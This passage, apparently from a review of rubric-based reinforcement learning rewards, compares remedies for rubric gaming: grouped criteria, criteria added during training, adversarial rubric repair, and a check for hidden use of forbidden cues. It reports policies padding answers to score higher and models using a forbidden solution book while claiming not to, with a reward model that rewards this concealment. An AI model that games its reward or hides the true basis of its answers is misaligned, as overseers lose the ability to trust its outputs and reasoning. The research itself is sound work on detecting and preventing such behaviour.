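*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a policy that misses the critical decision can make up the lost points on easier criteria. The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and adds a group's weight to the score only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, causes and warning signs might form one group and the two criteria about seeing a doctor another. The long answer completes only the first group and the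 short answer only the second, so both score 0.5 and the long answer no longer scores higher.

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. If the first group's clause prohibited delaying urgent care, the long answer's reward would fall to zero.

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward. If an answer meets each of three other criteria in a group with an independent probability of 0.5, meeting the fourth earns the group's weight only 12.5 per cent of the time. If the three probabilities are 0.9, it earns the weight 73 per cent of the time. A policy therefore gains much more from completing a nearly complete group than from meeting easy criteria scattered across groups. It gets almost no guidance on a group it is far from completing.

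The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising physicians wrote and that training didn't use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training, graded both.

| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
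| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary rubric training lost, and coverage also improved. The policy still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before training. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this area.

The researchers also tested simpler explanations for the loss of appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not change appropriateness, and a larger KL penalty restored it only when the policy stopped learning. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same data, without reinforcement learning, produced a model that scored above the untrained one. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss, about as much as ProRubric did. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues'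 results for overall ratings.

### Finding new criteria while the policy trains

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) extend the rubric during training because its writer can't foresee every habit the policy will develop. For each prompt, they sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria are added to the rubric for that update.

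One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility in acid. The original rubric gives both full marks. Comparing the answers can produce one criterion that rewards the useful addition and another that penalizes the irrelevant one. Some criteria that emerged during training directly discouraged padding, such as a requirement to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

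Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on how far the rubric can misdirect an update. Let $g_U$ be the update that true quality would give, $g_R$ the update from the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria that the rubric omits. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total size of the missing weights. If the missing criteria have weights of 6 and 4, that total is 10, and adding the first one reduces it to 4. This assumes that the new criterion is part of quality and has the right weight. Adding a spurious criterion with a weight of 5 would raise the total from 10 to 15. The formula gives only an upper limit, so lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a better update.

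They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with human-written rubrics and compared their method with the unchanged rubrics. They also tried adding the fixed requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues put in every checklist. The second AlpacaEval column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GPQA-Diamond |
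|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| With the fixed requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| With new criteria, compared with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Most of the rise from 46.4 to 55.0 disappears after the correction for length. Human-written rubrics raised the uncorrected win rate by 16 points but left the corrected rate almost unchanged. The new criteria then added 2.4 to 3.5 points to the corrected rate, and the fixed requirement, which needs almost no extra resources, added 2.3. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are a few questions each. The method probably helps, but the trial doesn't show whether it prevents a late decline, because the comparison policy with unchanged rubrics had not clearly declined.

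An evolving rubric is also harder to audit, because an answer's score depends on criteria that existed for a single update and aren't in the original rubric. *MetaRubric* keeps more continuity by preserving the initial rubric's intended requirements while it revises individual criteria and reweights groups in response to the policy's errors.

Ryu and colleagues address padding without inventing criteria for each case. They split an answer into units and define precision as the share that is both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score. With equal weights, an answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 gets

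$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 + 0.25} = 0.38,$$

while one with 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.69. A harmonic mean stays low when either part is low, so extra coverage can't compensate for an answer that is mostly padding. This is the reward whose policy GPT-5.4 usually preferred to the starting model. It still depends on a judge to decide what is correct and necessary, and those verdicts become a new target.

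### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before the policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model as an attacker to write an answer that meets the whole rubric but has a serious defect. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might only require the answer "Paris", so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks.

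An attack counts only if the rubric judge gives the defective answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect matters. Another model then rewrites the rubric, and the change is accepted only if the defective answer loses marks and a reviewer approves. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues first tested whether the finished rubrics ranked the better of two fixed answers higher. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, accuracy was 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0 for the best competing method and 77.1 for theirs. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible defects without writing out a defective answer. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than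 longer lists.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from each method. Their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, they led the next-best rubrics by 1.5 points for the smallest policy, 1.3 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Results corrected for length and style suggest that padding didn't produce the gains, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence against reward hacking. Without scores from a second judge throughout training, the final scores can't show whether the repaired rubrics delayed or reduced a decline.

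An attacker can find only the defects it tries, while a policy that samples thousands of answers may find stranger ones, such as answering the same question repeatedly until the text breaks off. The quality judge's mistakes also enter the rubric and affect every later update.

### Giving the scorer evidence that the policy did not write

All of these remedies still score only the answer's text, so when that text includes reasons, a reward model can't detect whether those reasons produced the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. In a second task, they asked it to choose a pronoun for a person in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and told it not to rely on stereotypes.

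The reward model gave high scores to correct answers that claimed to follow the instruction and lower scores to correct answers that admitted using the book, so it rewarded concealment. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of answers that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

To detect hidden use of the forbidden cue, Ferreira and colleagues ran each prompt again with the cue replaced. They swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or an occupation such as "toolmaker" for "person". If the model's answer changed, they added a sentence to the response acknowledging that the model had used the cue, and the reward model then scored the edited response. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was the one the cue suggested and the new answer was not.

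They then trained the policy with DPO on pairs that matched the highest-scoring of ten responses with the lowest-scoring. The table shows the percentage of test responses that used the cue without acknowledging it, for a small (8B) and a large (27B) reward model.

| Training | Maths, 8B | Maths, 27B | Pronouns, 8B | Pronouns, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
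| Ordinary reward | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Sentence added after any change | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Stricter version | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The method worked well for pronouns but had little effect in mathematics. One likely reason is that the reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, with or without an added sentence disclosing use of the book. If a correct answer scores 10, a wrong one scores 2, and the added sentence lowers the score by 5, the correct answer still leads 5 to 2. A stereotyped pronoun choice has no such advantage to offset the penalty.

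The added sentence also appears in responses that already admit using the cue, so training removes the advantage of hiding that use but doesn't specifically reward admitting it. The policy can respond by relying on the cue less, which is arguably better, since the instruction forbade using it.

The method can raise false alarms by chance, because a model that samples its answers may give a different answer even when the cue played no part. It also requires developers to know the forbidden cue and remove it without changing anything else, which is easy for an occupation and much harder for a subtle bias. The evaluation is less independent than in the other trials because, although it uses new prompts, it detects hidden use of the cue with the same comparison that determined when to add the sentence.

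### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main failure addressed | Extra cost | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and block dropout (*Rubric Dropout*) | judge error on recurring criteria | almost none | reference judge from another company |
| Balanced dimensions (Xia and colleagues) | imbalance | sorting the criteria once | AI-judged benchmarks and one answer key |
| Preference surplus (Xia and colleagues) | missing criterion | a second score for every answer | one AI-judged benchmark |
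| Groups that must hold together (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | imbalance | rewriting each rubric once | separate judge with physicians' criteria |
| New criteria during training (Rezaei and colleagues) | missing criterion | eight comparisons per prompt at every step | separate judge, AI-judged benchmarks and answer keys |
| Repair before training (Yang and colleagues) | missing or vague criterion | up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt | judge from the same family as the rubric judge |
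| Rerunning without the cue (Ferreira and colleagues) | unfaithful stated reason | extra answers and edited prompts | same test as in training |

The first six remedies address different weaknesses and seem worth combining, though their effects may not be additive. Balancing and dropout, for example, could interfere with each other, because balancing gives every dimension equal influence while dropout can remove a small dimension entirely on a given step. Xia and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

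Dropout could also undo the repair to a rubric. If the rubric on France gains a criterion about the continent and dropout removes it, the answer that places Paris in Asia earns full marks again on that step. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting some criteria from dropout but doesn't test this. A typical repaired rubric also has fewer than five criteria, and at least three are always kept, so dropout would have few to remove.

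Adding criteria during training might worsen the imbalance, because eight new criteria of a similar kind could outweigh everything else in a short rubric. Balanced dimensions would limit that effect, so the two methods together are one of the more promising combinations to test. The check for unfaithful reasons is the furthest from being tested alongside the others. Ferreira and colleagues used a general reward model and fixed pairs of responses, so their policy could not adapt to the check by trial and error, as a policy in rubric training would.
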